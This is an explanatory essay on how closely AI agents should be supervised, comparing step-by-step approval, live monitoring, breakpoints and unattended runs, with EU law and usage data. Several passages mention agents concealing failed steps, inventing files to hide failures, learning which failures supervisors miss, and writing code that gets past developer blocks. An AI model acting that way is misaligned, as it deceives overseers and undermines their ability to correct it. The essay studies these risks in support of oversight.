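# How much human supervision AI agents need

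## What supervising an AI agent involves

An AI agent is a software system that works through a task by taking actions with tools, such as running commands, editing files, filling in web forms and sending messages. Supervision, often called oversight, is everything that people or other systems do to check, steer, stop or correct an agent. The problem of how much to supervise a machine is older than the language models inside today's agents. Engineers working on remote-controlled undersea vehicles in the 1970s had to decide how much a machine should do before a person stepped in, and designers of office software faced the same question in the 1990s. It is more pressing with agents because one request can set off hundreds of actions over several hours, and somebody has to choose which of those actions, if any, a person should see before they happen. Most of the evidence on that choice comes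 from software work, and companies that sell agents produced much of it.

### Agents, tool calls and the moments for a check

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats an agent as a configured system and distinguishes its parts. The model proposes what to do next. The harness, which is the software around the model, determines what the model sees, which tools it can reach, whose credentials it uses and when a run ends. The environment, such as a company's servers, holds the state that the agent's actions change. A user or institution sets the objective and grants the authority to pursue it. During a run, the harness carries out each step the model proposes through a tool and returns the result to the model, which uses it to propose the next step.

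A tool call is a single action that an agent takes through a tool. The clearest tool calls name an operation and its arguments, such as "delete" and a list of customer numbers, so the service that receives the call can verify the caller, check that the arguments have the right form and record the request. An agent that operates a screen by mouse and keyboard gives a supervisor much less information.

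A company might ask a coding agent to clean up its customer database by merging duplicate accounts and removing inactive ones. The agent would do this in five steps.

| Step | What it changes | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the schema (the description of the database's tables) | Nothing | Nothing to undo |
| Writes a clean-up script | Adds a file | Yes, by deleting the file |
| Tests the script on a copy | Alters the copy | Yes, by making a fresh copy |
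| Runs the script on the live system | Alters customers' records | For a while, if a recent backup exists |
| Emails the customers affected | Puts messages in inboxes | No |

The first step only reads data. The other four are mutating actions, meaning they change the state of something outside the agent. A mutating action is reversible if someone can undo its effects, without unacceptable loss or effort, before they have spread. The live run shows why spread matters. The company can restore last night's backup, but it then loses whatever customers did this morning, and by the afternoon an invoicing system may have billed the merged accounts. The third and fourth steps may be the same tool call with a different database address in one argument, so a supervisor who sorts actions by type (allowing scripts but requiring sign-off for emails, for example) will approve both.

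A check can come before an action, during a run or after it. Before an action, the agent waits while a person or another program allows, changes or refuses what it proposes. During a run, someone follows the actions as they occur and can interrupt. The work keeps moving, but the supervisor has to notice a problem before the agent finishes causing it, and an engineer who stops the live script halfway still has to deal with the changes it has already made. After the run, a reviewer reads the log, inspects the result and repairs what is wrong. That is often enough for the script, but once the emails have been sent, the reviewer can do little more than apologize. Zhu and Cai insist that such a review compare the actual state of the environment with what the user asked for and with the rules that applied. Asking the same model whether it succeeded is not an adequate check.

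### Ten levels for a single step

Later writers usually trace the idea of a spectrum between manual work and full automation to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Their subject was vehicles and manipulator arms that an operator controls from a distance. They thought a fully autonomous machine beyond the engineering of the day, and intermediate levels offered part of the benefit without one. Their original table filled three pages. The condensed form in general circulation comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, and runs roughly as follows:

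1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only on request.
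9. The computer acts and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

Permission prompts are at level 5, where a person must approve a tool call before it runs. At level 6, the agent goes ahead unless the person objects before a deadline. From level 7 up, the person finds out about the action afterwards or not at all.

*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) points out that the title of the original table limited it to the choices open to person and computer in "a single elemental decisive step". The condensed version dropped this restriction. Other researchers went on to apply the levels to whole activities involving teams of people and machines, and Sheridan later remarked that readers had taken the levels more seriously than expected. The restriction matters a good deal for agents. A database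 clean-up contains many decisive steps, so an agent doing one has no single level. A scale for one step also has little room for checks during a run. In the fuller wording of level 6 that Johnson and colleagues discuss, the computer informs the person in time to stop the action. This presupposes that somebody is watching, yet the scheme contains no function for stopping.

Parasuraman and colleagues revised the scale so that the level of automation can differ across four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. In the step that alters customer records, for example, the agent can search every record for likely duplicates and score how alike they are without help. An employee then decides which pairs to merge, and the agent merges them. Automation is high for gathering, analysis and action, but low for the decision. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation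 changes human activity as well as replacing it. Here, the employee who used to look for duplicates now judges a list of them, which is a different job with different possible mistakes.

Johnson and colleagues consider this repair too small because it ignores how the functions depend on one another. If the agent shows fifty pairs out of five hundred, and the employee has no other way to see the rest, the agent has already made most of the decision, whatever setting the chart assigns to it. They also distinguish two meanings of autonomy. Self-sufficiency is the capacity to do a job without outside help, and self-directedness is freedom from outside control. On their analysis, a machine rated as semi-autonomous, at level 6 of 10, can be entirely self-sufficient because it does all the task work, yet have no self-directedness because it works only at a person's direction.

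### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Fixed levels divide the work between person and machine in advance. With mixed initiative, either one may take the lead, ask a question or hand over control as the work goes on. James Allen, who introduces the field in the essays published as *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, described it as a flexible strategy in which "each agent can contribute to the task what it does best". An agent here may be a person or a program.

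In 1999 Eric Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, gave the idea a decision rule. His test case was LookOut, a Microsoft Research system that read the email a user had just opened and offered to turn it into a calendar appointment. The system could not know whether the user wanted one. It had a probability, p, which came from a text classifier that Horvitz's team first trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. It also had a choice of three responses: go ahead, ask the user, or do nothing. Each response has one value if the user wants the service and another if the user does not, and its expected value weights the two by their probabilities:

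expected value = p × (value if wanted) + (1 − p) × (value if unwanted)

The system picks the response with the highest expected score. Suppose, using invented numbers on Horvitz's scale from zero to one, that LookOut scores 1 for making an appointment the user wanted and 1 for staying silent when the user wanted nothing. It scores 0 for opening an appointment window the user didn't want, and 0.5 for staying silent when the user wanted help. A question bothers any user a little, so asking scores 0.9 if the user wants the service and 0.8 if not. If p is the probability that the user wants the service, the expected score is p for going ahead, 1 − 0.5p for doing nothing, and 0.8 + 0.1p for asking. The system therefore does nothing when p is below one third, asks when p is between one third and about 0.89, and goes ahead when p is higher.

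The thresholds depend on the circumstances. If an unwanted window were only a slight nuisance, worth 0.6 instead of 0, the system should go ahead once the probability that the user wants the window reaches two thirds. In Horvitz's examples, deep concentration on other work raises the threshold for acting because it makes an unwanted interruption worse, while a larger screen lowers the threshold because the window covers less of it. Users could set the values themselves or set the thresholds directly.

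Horvitz lists twelve principles, several of which deal with what happens after the system guesses wrong. Users should be able to start or dismiss the service easily and refine its output. The system should time its offers of help to the user's attention, and his team found that people spend more time on long messages before they welcome help with scheduling. When the system is unsure, it should do less but do it correctly. For example, when LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the relevant week and left the rest to the user.

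The rule also applies to agents, with some changes. With LookOut, the uncertainty was about the user's goal, and the typical mistake was an unwanted appointment, which the user could discard. The company with the database has already stated its goal, but its agent may be unable to tell whether two accounts under one surname belong to the same customer. The harm from a wrong guess depends heavily on whether anyone can restore the record. The rule also requires well-calibrated probabilities. An agent that assigns 95% to guesses that are right 70% of the time will go ahead in cases where it should ask.

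### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) is the most direct attempt to adapt the spectrum to present-day agents. It defines autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and names each of its five levels after the user's role. The table shows what the user controls and what the database clean-up would look like at each level.

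| Level and role | What the user controls | The database clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The plan and all substantive decisions; the agent acts only on request or after approval | An engineer writes the script, and the agent explains tables and suggests code |
| 2. Collaborator | A share of the planning and the work, with freedom to edit the agent's part or take it over at any time | The agent writes the matching code; the engineer corrects it and keeps the live run |
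| 3. Consultant | Feedback, preferences and requests for changes, but no direct takeover | The agent does most of the work and asks which accounts count as duplicates |
| 4. Approver | Approval of consequential actions, the conditions that call for it, and help when the agent cannot proceed | The agent works alone until the live run, waits for a yes, and waits again before the emails |
| 5. Observer | An emergency off-switch, with logs to read | The agent goes from schema to emails by itself |

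The roles of consultant and approver are the easiest to confuse. Feng and colleagues use the example of an agent writing a research report on the economic effects of generative AI. A level 3 agent, which treats the user as a consultant, might ask what the finished report most needs to do. A level 4 agent, which treats the user as an approver, picks a format and asks for confirmation. The approver can still say no, but the agent decides what to propose. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issued the request, which may be another AI system, so an approver need not be a person.

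"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. It holds the model, tools, environment and request constant, changes only the user's part, and describes a workable agent at every level of autonomy. A highly capable agent that must consult its user before each action has low autonomy, while a program that can only call a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching. The paper also distinguishes autonomy from agency, which it treats as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. A developer can therefore lower an agent's agency by restricting its tools, and separately lower its autonomy by making it ask for approval.

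Zhu and Cai give another argument for the separation. A model that reasons well may have no authority to act, while a weak model may hold broad credentials. Because a single scale of autonomy hides this difference, they place systems on three: how much authority the user has delegated, how long goals and permissions persist, and how directly actions reach the outside world. Similarly, they argue that a popular capability metric, the length of task (in human working time) that a system completes half the time, does not measure how long the system can safely go unattended.

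Feng and colleagues separate an agent's level from its capability less cleanly when they turn to measurement. They propose to run an agent on a set of tasks, first with no help and then with increasing help, until it passes some threshold of success. The least involvement it needs to pass determines its level. An agent that fails alone but passes with a collaborator would therefore count as level 2 because of its limited capability, whatever its designers intended. I think capability limits which levels are sensible, but someone still has to choose among them.

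In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues score an agent for impact and oversight by reading the code that runs it, which takes less work. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a first pass, but object that it misses how the user and agent interact. The five roles leave out what the agent's actions can do, which the impact score takes into account along with who is watching.

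### One task, several levels

No single one of the five levels suits the whole clean-up. At level 5, the emails would reach customers without anyone reviewing them, and at level 1 an engineer would spend the day on steps that could do no harm. A sensible company would use different levels for different steps. The agent can read the schema and test on the copy at level 5, because reading changes nothing and the copy is disposable. Writing the script calls for level 3 on at least one point, since the schema does not show which accounts the company regards as duplicates. The live run suits level 4, with the test results in front of the approver. For the emails, the company may want level 2, so that someone who knows the customers can rewrite the text.

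When levels are mixed, someone has to decide which steps fall under which level, either beforehand or by trusting the agent to recognise them. Feng and colleagues list as an open question whether an agent told to seek approval for consequential actions can reliably identify them. Approval also adds little protection if the user gives it little attention. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can earn money on its own as soon as a user clicks to approve, which carries much the same risk as one that needs no click.

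Serious arguments support each of four arrangements for supervising an agent. A person can supervise continuously, watching the agent or answering a permission prompt before each action. The agent can work freely between breakpoints, which are predefined points where it must stop for a decision. An automated reviewer, a separate AI system, can allow or block actions and pass the doubtful ones to a person. Or the agent can run unattended until it finishes, within technical limits on what it can access. The choice among them depends on whether people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them, whether agents and automated reviewers stop at the right moments, and how much it matters whether an action can be undone.

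## The case for continuous supervision by a person

Continuous supervision can mean step-by-step approval, where a person answers a permission prompt before every tool call, or live monitoring, where a person watches the agent work and can interrupt it. In the database clean-up, an engineer who approves every step must approve even the commands that only read the schema, while an engineer who monitors can let them run.

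Approval is the better protection against a single, plainly bad action, because nothing happens until the engineer has had a chance to refuse. This matters most for the emails. Monitoring is better suited to harm that builds up over several steps. Suppose the agent moves old orders into an archive to speed up the database, and twenty commands later deletes every account that has no orders. Each command looks sensible in its own prompt, but together they erase the accounts of the company's oldest customers. Someone who has followed the whole run is more likely to notice the connection than someone who answers prompts one at a time, between other jobs.

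### Why the check has to come during the run

Both forms depend on the claim that testing an agent beforehand and inspecting its work afterwards are not enough. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue this in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Because agents choose their own steps in tasks that nobody has specified in detail, developers cannot list everything an agent might do. An agent that picks one of ten tools at each of twenty steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences, before counting the different arguments it could pass to each tool. Developers can test a sample, but a sample gives weak evidence about rare failures. If 3,000 test runs pass without a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Testing behaviour over many steps also costs far more than testing single answers, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi think most organisations that deploy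 agents cannot afford reliable coverage.

Reviewing only the finished work can also miss harm the agent did along the way. An agent asked to remove duplicates from a customer database may return one with no duplicates and the right number of customers, yet have sent the whole customer list to an outside service to compare addresses. The database wouldn't show this, and the agent's summary might not either, because agents sometimes give misleading accounts of what they did or conceal that a step failed. A reviewer could find the transfer in a complete log, but only after the data had left the company. The argument for having a person check the work as it happens is therefore strongest where the harm is hard to reverse.

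A person who has followed the work is also better placed to take it over. Such a person has what human-factors researchers call situation awareness, meaning that they perceive what is going on and understand it. If the agent fails halfway through the live run, an engineer with this knowledge can tell which tables it has altered and which it has not reached. An engineer who hasn't followed the run has to work that out first, while customers keep using the system. Human-factors researchers also warn that situation awareness declines when people change from doing a job to passively receiving information about it, so having the run on a screen may not be enough.

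### The argument against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues had already argued for a limit on autonomy in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They define a fully autonomous agent as a system that can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance. This is the highest of five levels, which differ in how much of the program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Over the next three levels, the model gains control first over which branch of the program to follow, then over which function to call and with what arguments, and then over which steps to take and when to stop.

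The researchers gathered claims about agents from the research literature, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports, and sorted them under fourteen values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They then considered how giving up more human control affects each value. Some results were mixed. For example, an accurate agent saves more time when it has more freedom, but an inaccurate one makes more errors that people have to find and fix. For privacy, security and safety, they concluded that risk rises with autonomy.

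Their clearest reason is security. On the first four levels, developers control what code the agent can reach, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with third parties. An agent that writes its own code can get around such a block in a way no developer foresaw. Guardrails in general have this problem, because people write them for the actions they have thought of. Mitchell and colleagues add that harmless operations can combine into harmful ones, and that people tend to trust a system that is usually right even when it is wrong. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed over 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by comparing separate warning systems.

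Supporters of full autonomy reply that it could help researchers understand human intelligence, offset human irrationality, or form part of a general AI that helps solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even over a general AI. They see benefits in partially autonomous agents but no clear benefit in making them fully autonomous.

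The survey identifies kinds of risk but does not measure how often each occurs or how far a supervisor reduces it. The definition is also unclear in borderline cases. Coding agents routinely write and run new code, which puts them at the top of the scale. Yet a coding agent confined to an isolated machine stays within limits set in advance, so the written definition excludes it. Most importantly for the choice between arrangements, the paper requires that someone be able to refuse but does not settle how often a person should intervene. In the missile alarm, people checked one momentous conclusion against independent evidence, which is much less supervision than approving every step.

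### How supervision wears down the supervisor

The 2026 paper's central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer," reducing their attention during a session and their skill over months or years.

Attention suffers because the supervisor is usually also the user. Users want the task finished, but they are also supposed to judge each step as an expert would, remember what the agent has done and foresee what could go wrong. The agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them, so people take shortcuts. In research that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Answering too many approval prompts also makes people less attentive, which is known as approval fatigue. People also accept a system's suggestions even when they are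 wrong (automation bias), and agree more readily with a recommendation they have seen before forming their own view (anchoring).

The decline in skill extends what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in. Someone who stops merging customer accounts by hand gradually gets worse at judging which accounts belong together, and a newcomer may never learn to. The evidence here is less direct. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite signs of lost skill among doctors who had worked with AI in colonoscopies, and lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Both studies tested people using AI in their own work, not people supervising agents. Leaving an agent unattended would give people even less practice, so evidence of lost skill does not favour supervising less.

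Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also fear a feedback loop. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and often judge deployed agents by how many tasks they complete and how rarely users object. If a tired supervisor approves a plan because it reads well, and the developer counts that approval as a success, training favours plans that are confident, simplified and easy to skim. The next supervisor then finds less to question and approves faster. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever approval stands in for careful approval, which is harder to count. In a worse version, an agent learns which failures its supervisors rarely notice, and its training rewards it for confining problems to those.

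The paper describes the loop as potential and does not measure a complete cycle in a deployed agent, but it does have evidence for some of the links. For instance, people prefer and trust models that are too quick to agree with them, and researchers have observed agents that invent files or substitute sources to hide a failure. A developer could also break the loop by checking approvals against independent evidence of whether the approved actions were right.

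### Redesigning the supervisor's job

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi treat a supervisor's attention as scarce, so they are not defending constant permission prompts. They want developers and employers to reserve that attention for decisions that need human judgement, and to keep people fit to make those decisions.

Some of their remedies change how the supervisor makes each decision. The supervisor can record a view before seeing the agent's. In the clean-up, the engineer would decide which accounts in a small sample belong together, and only then open the agent's list of proposed merges. This weakens anchoring and leaves a record to compare with the final decision. When the stakes are high, the interface can have the supervisor state what assumption an approval depends on. Batch review replaces a string of prompts with a single review of a finished unit of work, such as all the changes the script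 would make. The engineer in the earlier example would see the archived orders and the deleted accounts side by side. Software can check anything that needs no judgement, such as whether a recent backup exists.

An employer can test whether the supervisor is still paying attention by planting known errors in the agent's output and counting how many the supervisor finds. Airport security similarly projects images of dangerous objects onto X-rays of bags. If the supervisor misses a planted error, the employer can respond with a break, a change of task or retraining. But the employer needs many planted errors before drawing conclusions about one person, because a supervisor who finds seven out of ten might have a true catch rate anywhere between about 35% and 93%. The employer also has to make sure that planted errors never run on the live system, even if the supervisor approves them.

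Other remedies change working conditions. Enforced breaks limit long sessions, and rotation keeps people's skills in use by moving them between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it. Separate roles ensure that nobody who gains from an approval can grant it. At the company with the database, the engineer with the deadline should not sign off the live run. Like planted errors, these measures work even when the supervisor's judgement has already slipped.

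These remedies have drawbacks. A separate reviewer adds a salary, and software that records how long people take over each approval is workplace surveillance that an employer could use in performance reviews. Early evidence suggests that users may dislike systems that reduce their overreliance. Much of the evidence for these remedies comes from fields other than AI agents, and two of the monitoring methods are presented as original proposals.

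One of the three objections they consider is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines and autocomplete. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions within a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This reply shows that the comparison is loose, but not that people fail to adapt.

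Another objection is that better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs, would solve the problem. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi partly agree, since batch review is itself a tool. But explanations can be wrong, can increase misplaced trust, and require attention from a supervisor who is already running out of it. A better interface also cannot shorten a six-hour session or provide a supervisor who understands the work.

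The third objection is that well-aligned AI will make human oversight obsolete. Proponents of continuous supervision answer that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, while safety frameworks and regulation call for oversight today. They also doubt that training on users' preferences can replace oversight, because users reward fluent and agreeable output even when it makes them less critical.

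### What EU law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many used in hiring, education, critical infrastructure and border control. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Providers can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

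The people in charge of oversight must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

The oversight that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires is closer to live monitoring than to step-by-step approval. The article prescribes a check before action only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

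Showing that oversight works is difficult. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes possible tests that range from simple checklists to expensive trials of how effective the oversight is. A trial is needed to find out whether people press a stop button in time, because a checklist can confirm only that the button exists.

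The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed them, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems inside products such as lifts and toys, according to the European Commission. Stand-alone systems already on the market by 2 December 2027 come under the rules only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, though Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent that screens job applicants would probably have to meet Article 14, while one that tidies a customer database probably would not.

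### From approving to watching

Usage data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, show how people supervise agents when the choice is theirs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from two sources, collected from late 2025 to early 2026. The first is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. The second is a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public programming interface, which customers use to build their own agents. This source covers thousands of customers, but the researchers could examine each call only in isolation. To protect privacy, they had Claude classify the material instead of reading it themselves.

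| What Anthropic measured | Lower value | Higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions with full auto-approval | About 20%, users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40%, users with about 750 sessions |
| Claude Code turns that the user interrupted | 5%, users with about 10 sessions | About 9%, more experienced users |
| Tool calls with some human involvement (public interface) | 67%, high-complexity tasks | 87%, minimal-complexity tasks |

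A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, it asks a question or the user interrupts. Anthropic thinks users supervise differently as they gain experience. New users approve each action and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The fall in human involvement on complex tasks is consistent with this, since approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Anthropic concludes that governments should not require people to approve every action. It sells the agents that such a rule would slow down, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, who do not share that interest, do not want constant prompts either.

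The figures also fit less favorable explanations. Claude Code requests approval by default, so some of the rise in auto-approval may only reflect users learning to change a setting. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Anthropic acknowledges both possibilities. The interruption rate also covers all interactive sessions at each level of experience. Well over half the turns in question could come from sessions where the user was still answering approval prompts, so the experienced users' extra interruptions may not have come from the sessions they auto-approved.

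The change is modest in any case. The Decoder, a news site, reported the same results under a heading saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Experienced users leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted. That alone does not prove neglect, because the median turn lasts about 45 seconds and many turns offer little to interrupt. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who had enough help to continue alone, or who wanted to take the next step themselves. Many interruptions were ordinary steering, and stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons.

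It is hard to infer from such counts how closely people are watching. In Anthropic's records of its own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less help, because they were watching less closely, or both. The public-interface figures of 87% and 67% are also hard to interpret. They are upper limits because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The researchers also could not tell how experienced the users were.

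The study measures what users did, not how many errors they missed. Suppose ten turns in every hundred contain a serious mistake and users interrupt nine. That 9% interruption rate might mean they caught nine of the ten mistakes, or that they stopped nine slow turns with no serious mistake and missed all ten. Researchers could distinguish between these cases by planting the same harmless mistakes in the auto-approved sessions of new and experienced users and comparing how many each group stopped.

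## The case for stopping at set points

Breakpoints let a company decide before a run where its agent must stop, and leave the agent to work alone in between. The first argument for them is that human attention is limited. Suppose the database clean-up takes 200 tool calls, and 196 of them only read data, edit the script or alter the disposable copy. An engineer who spends twenty seconds on each permission prompt spends 67 minutes in all, 65 of them on actions that could do little lasting harm. The four important prompts are mixed in with the rest and get eighty seconds in total. If the company replaces the prompts with three breakpoints, the engineer can spend 22 minutes on each in the same total time. That is enough to read the script, check a sample of the merges and ask why two accounts with different dates of birth count as one customer. A breakpoint can also show several changes together,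 which helps catch harm like the archived orders and deleted accounts, where each command looked sensible alone.

This reasoning assumes that dangerous actions are rare and that someone can roughly predict where they will occur. The clean-up fits these assumptions because the danger lies mostly in the live run and the emails. They don't hold for an agent that answers customers' messages all day, because every reply is a small action that can't be undone, with no long harmless stretch between replies. The reasoning also assumes that people use the extra time to check more carefully. Experiments are needed to test whether they are more likely to refuse a bad plan than a bad prompt.

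Many experienced users want to work this way. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 software engineers who use coding agents, 20 of whom had programmed for at least eight years. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The paper also cites an experiment by Jieyu Zhou and colleagues in which 81% of 48 participants preferred checks along the way to a single confirmation at the end. These preferences do not show that milestone checks catch more mistakes, though. The engineers' most common worry, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review, and such bugs could pass a milestone check too. Twelve worried about losing their understanding of the code, and long stretches of unattended work could make that loss worse.

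### Five kinds of breakpoint

| When the agent stops | In the database clean-up | What a person can catch | What can get past |
|---|---|---|---|
| After planning | Before it writes the script | A misread goal or a missing rule | Problems that appear only once work starts |
| Before a consequential action | Before the live run, and again before the emails | The wrong target or the wrong moment | Harmful actions that nobody listed as consequential |
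| At a milestone | After the test on the copy | Changes that do harm in combination | Details buried in a large batch |
| At a limit | After an hour, $50 of computing or 500 merges | Loops, runaway costs and spreading changes | Bad actions within the limit |
| When it is unsure | When two similar accounts may belong to different people | Questions that nobody foresaw | Confident mistakes |

A plan is the easiest thing to correct because the agent has changed nothing yet. For example, an agent might plan to treat customers as inactive if they have not logged in for a year. Someone in sales may know that the company's oldest customers order by phone and never log in, and can fix the rule in one sentence. But the agent writes its plan before it has learned most of what it will learn. Once it reads the data, it may find that family members often share an email address, so merging records by email,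 which sounded right in the plan, would combine different people.

A stop before a consequential action is useful however the agent got there, because it gives a person a last chance to check that the script points at the right database, or that someone has warned the support team about the emails. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask the person for a yes or no, or can return control so that the person can change the details first. With the second option, an engineer could run the script on one region's customers before the rest. OpenAI required users of Operator, an early agent that worked through a web browser, to supervise it actively on sensitive sites such as email, and had it decline some high-risk tasks altogether. The weakness of set stops is that the list of consequential actions may be incomplete. If it contains only "delete" and "send", an update that marks every account as closed will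 go through without a stop.

Milestone reviews let the person check what the agent has done instead of what it plans to do. After the test on the copy, the engineer can compare the accounts before and after while every change can still be discarded. These reviews take effort. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, and some of them found an agent's code slow to read because they had not written it. After each correction they had to review the whole output again, in case the agent had changed other parts too. Two developers also found it unreliable to redirect an agent mid-run, and one preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Small batches ease both problems, especially if the company saves a copy of the work at each milestone, so that a restart repeats one stage instead of the whole run.

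Limits on time, money or scope require no judgement from the agent. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that after 30 minutes to an hour an agent starts doing things nobody asked for. A time limit can stop the agent at that point. Time and money are poor guides to damage, however, since an agent can delete a table of customers in less than a second. A limit on scope tracks damage more closely. If an engineer expects a script to make about 300 merges, software can halt it at 500.

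An agent that stops when it is unsure applies something like Horvitz's rule for choosing between acting and asking. This is the only breakpoint that lets the agent ask a question nobody thought of beforehand. It fails when the agent is wrong but confident. One of the developers estimated that about 10% of an agent's explanations of its own actions were wrong, and said that its confident tone hid the errors.

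Working designs combine several kinds of breakpoint. In Microsoft's Magentic-UI, the user and the agent plan together and can hand control back and forth during the run, and the agent needs the user's approval for certain actions. In the clean-up, the engineer and the agent would first agree on who counts as inactive, and the agent would need approval before sending the emails. The engineer could also take over to merge the hardest accounts, then hand the rest back to the agent.

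### Fewer stops for agents that earn them

By 2026, AI developers and governments had largely come to agree that agents should stop at defined points for people to make decisions, and that people should check each action according to its risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, for example, asks organisations to define points that require human approval, and names four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and boundaries set by the user.

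Risk, reversibility and sensitivity can point to different steps. The live run carries the most risk, though a backup makes part of it reversible. A single email does less damage, but nobody can recall it. Reading customers' payment details changes nothing, but the company may want a stop there because the data is sensitive. If it put breakpoints only on actions that change something, it would miss that step.

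Under the same principle, the company should relax its approval requirements only after the agent has proved reliable. After several good monthly clean-ups, for instance, the engineer might stop reviewing the script and look only at the list of merges.

However, a short record of success is weak evidence. An agent that fails 45% of the time still has about a one-in-twenty chance of completing five runs without a failure. As with testing before deployment, evidence about rare failures takes thousands of runs, which a monthly job will probably never provide. Earned autonomy therefore suits actions that are frequent and easy to repair. The record also applies only to the kind of work that produced it. Good merges are no evidence that the agent writes good emails, and a new version of the model may behave differently from the one that earned the record.

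### Rules for stopping, and judgement about when

A company can write a stop into the software around the agent, or rely on the model to recognise when one is due. Companies that train models try to teach that judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. Its first priority is that Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight, for example when an authorised person tells it to stop an action. Accepting a stop is different from asking for one, however. The document also says that excessive caution has real downsides and that an unhelpful response is not automatically safe. An agent that interrupted the clean-up forty times with small questions would do badly by that standard.

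Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules. They think rules make most sense where errors would be so serious that predictability becomes critical, where judgement may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. For the clean-up, this reasoning supports fixed stops before the live run and the emails. The agent can decide for itself on smaller questions, such as whether to ask about two accounts with the same surname.

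OpenAI has a similar document for its own models, the *Model Spec*. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions can come from OpenAI, developers and users, and that a "chain of command" settles which of them apply. Where the instructions leave gaps, an agent should fill in the details itself while carefully controlling its side effects in the real world. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* lists ways to reduce the impact of errors, including controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty, staying within bounds and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions.

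Both companies want a model that makes small decisions without asking. They also sell agents, and customers would soon tire of one that asked about everything. OpenAI wants more care when an action affects the outside world, so an agent could name the script freely but should be careful with anything that reaches customers. Askell and Carlsmith put more weight on people's ability to step in and correct the model.

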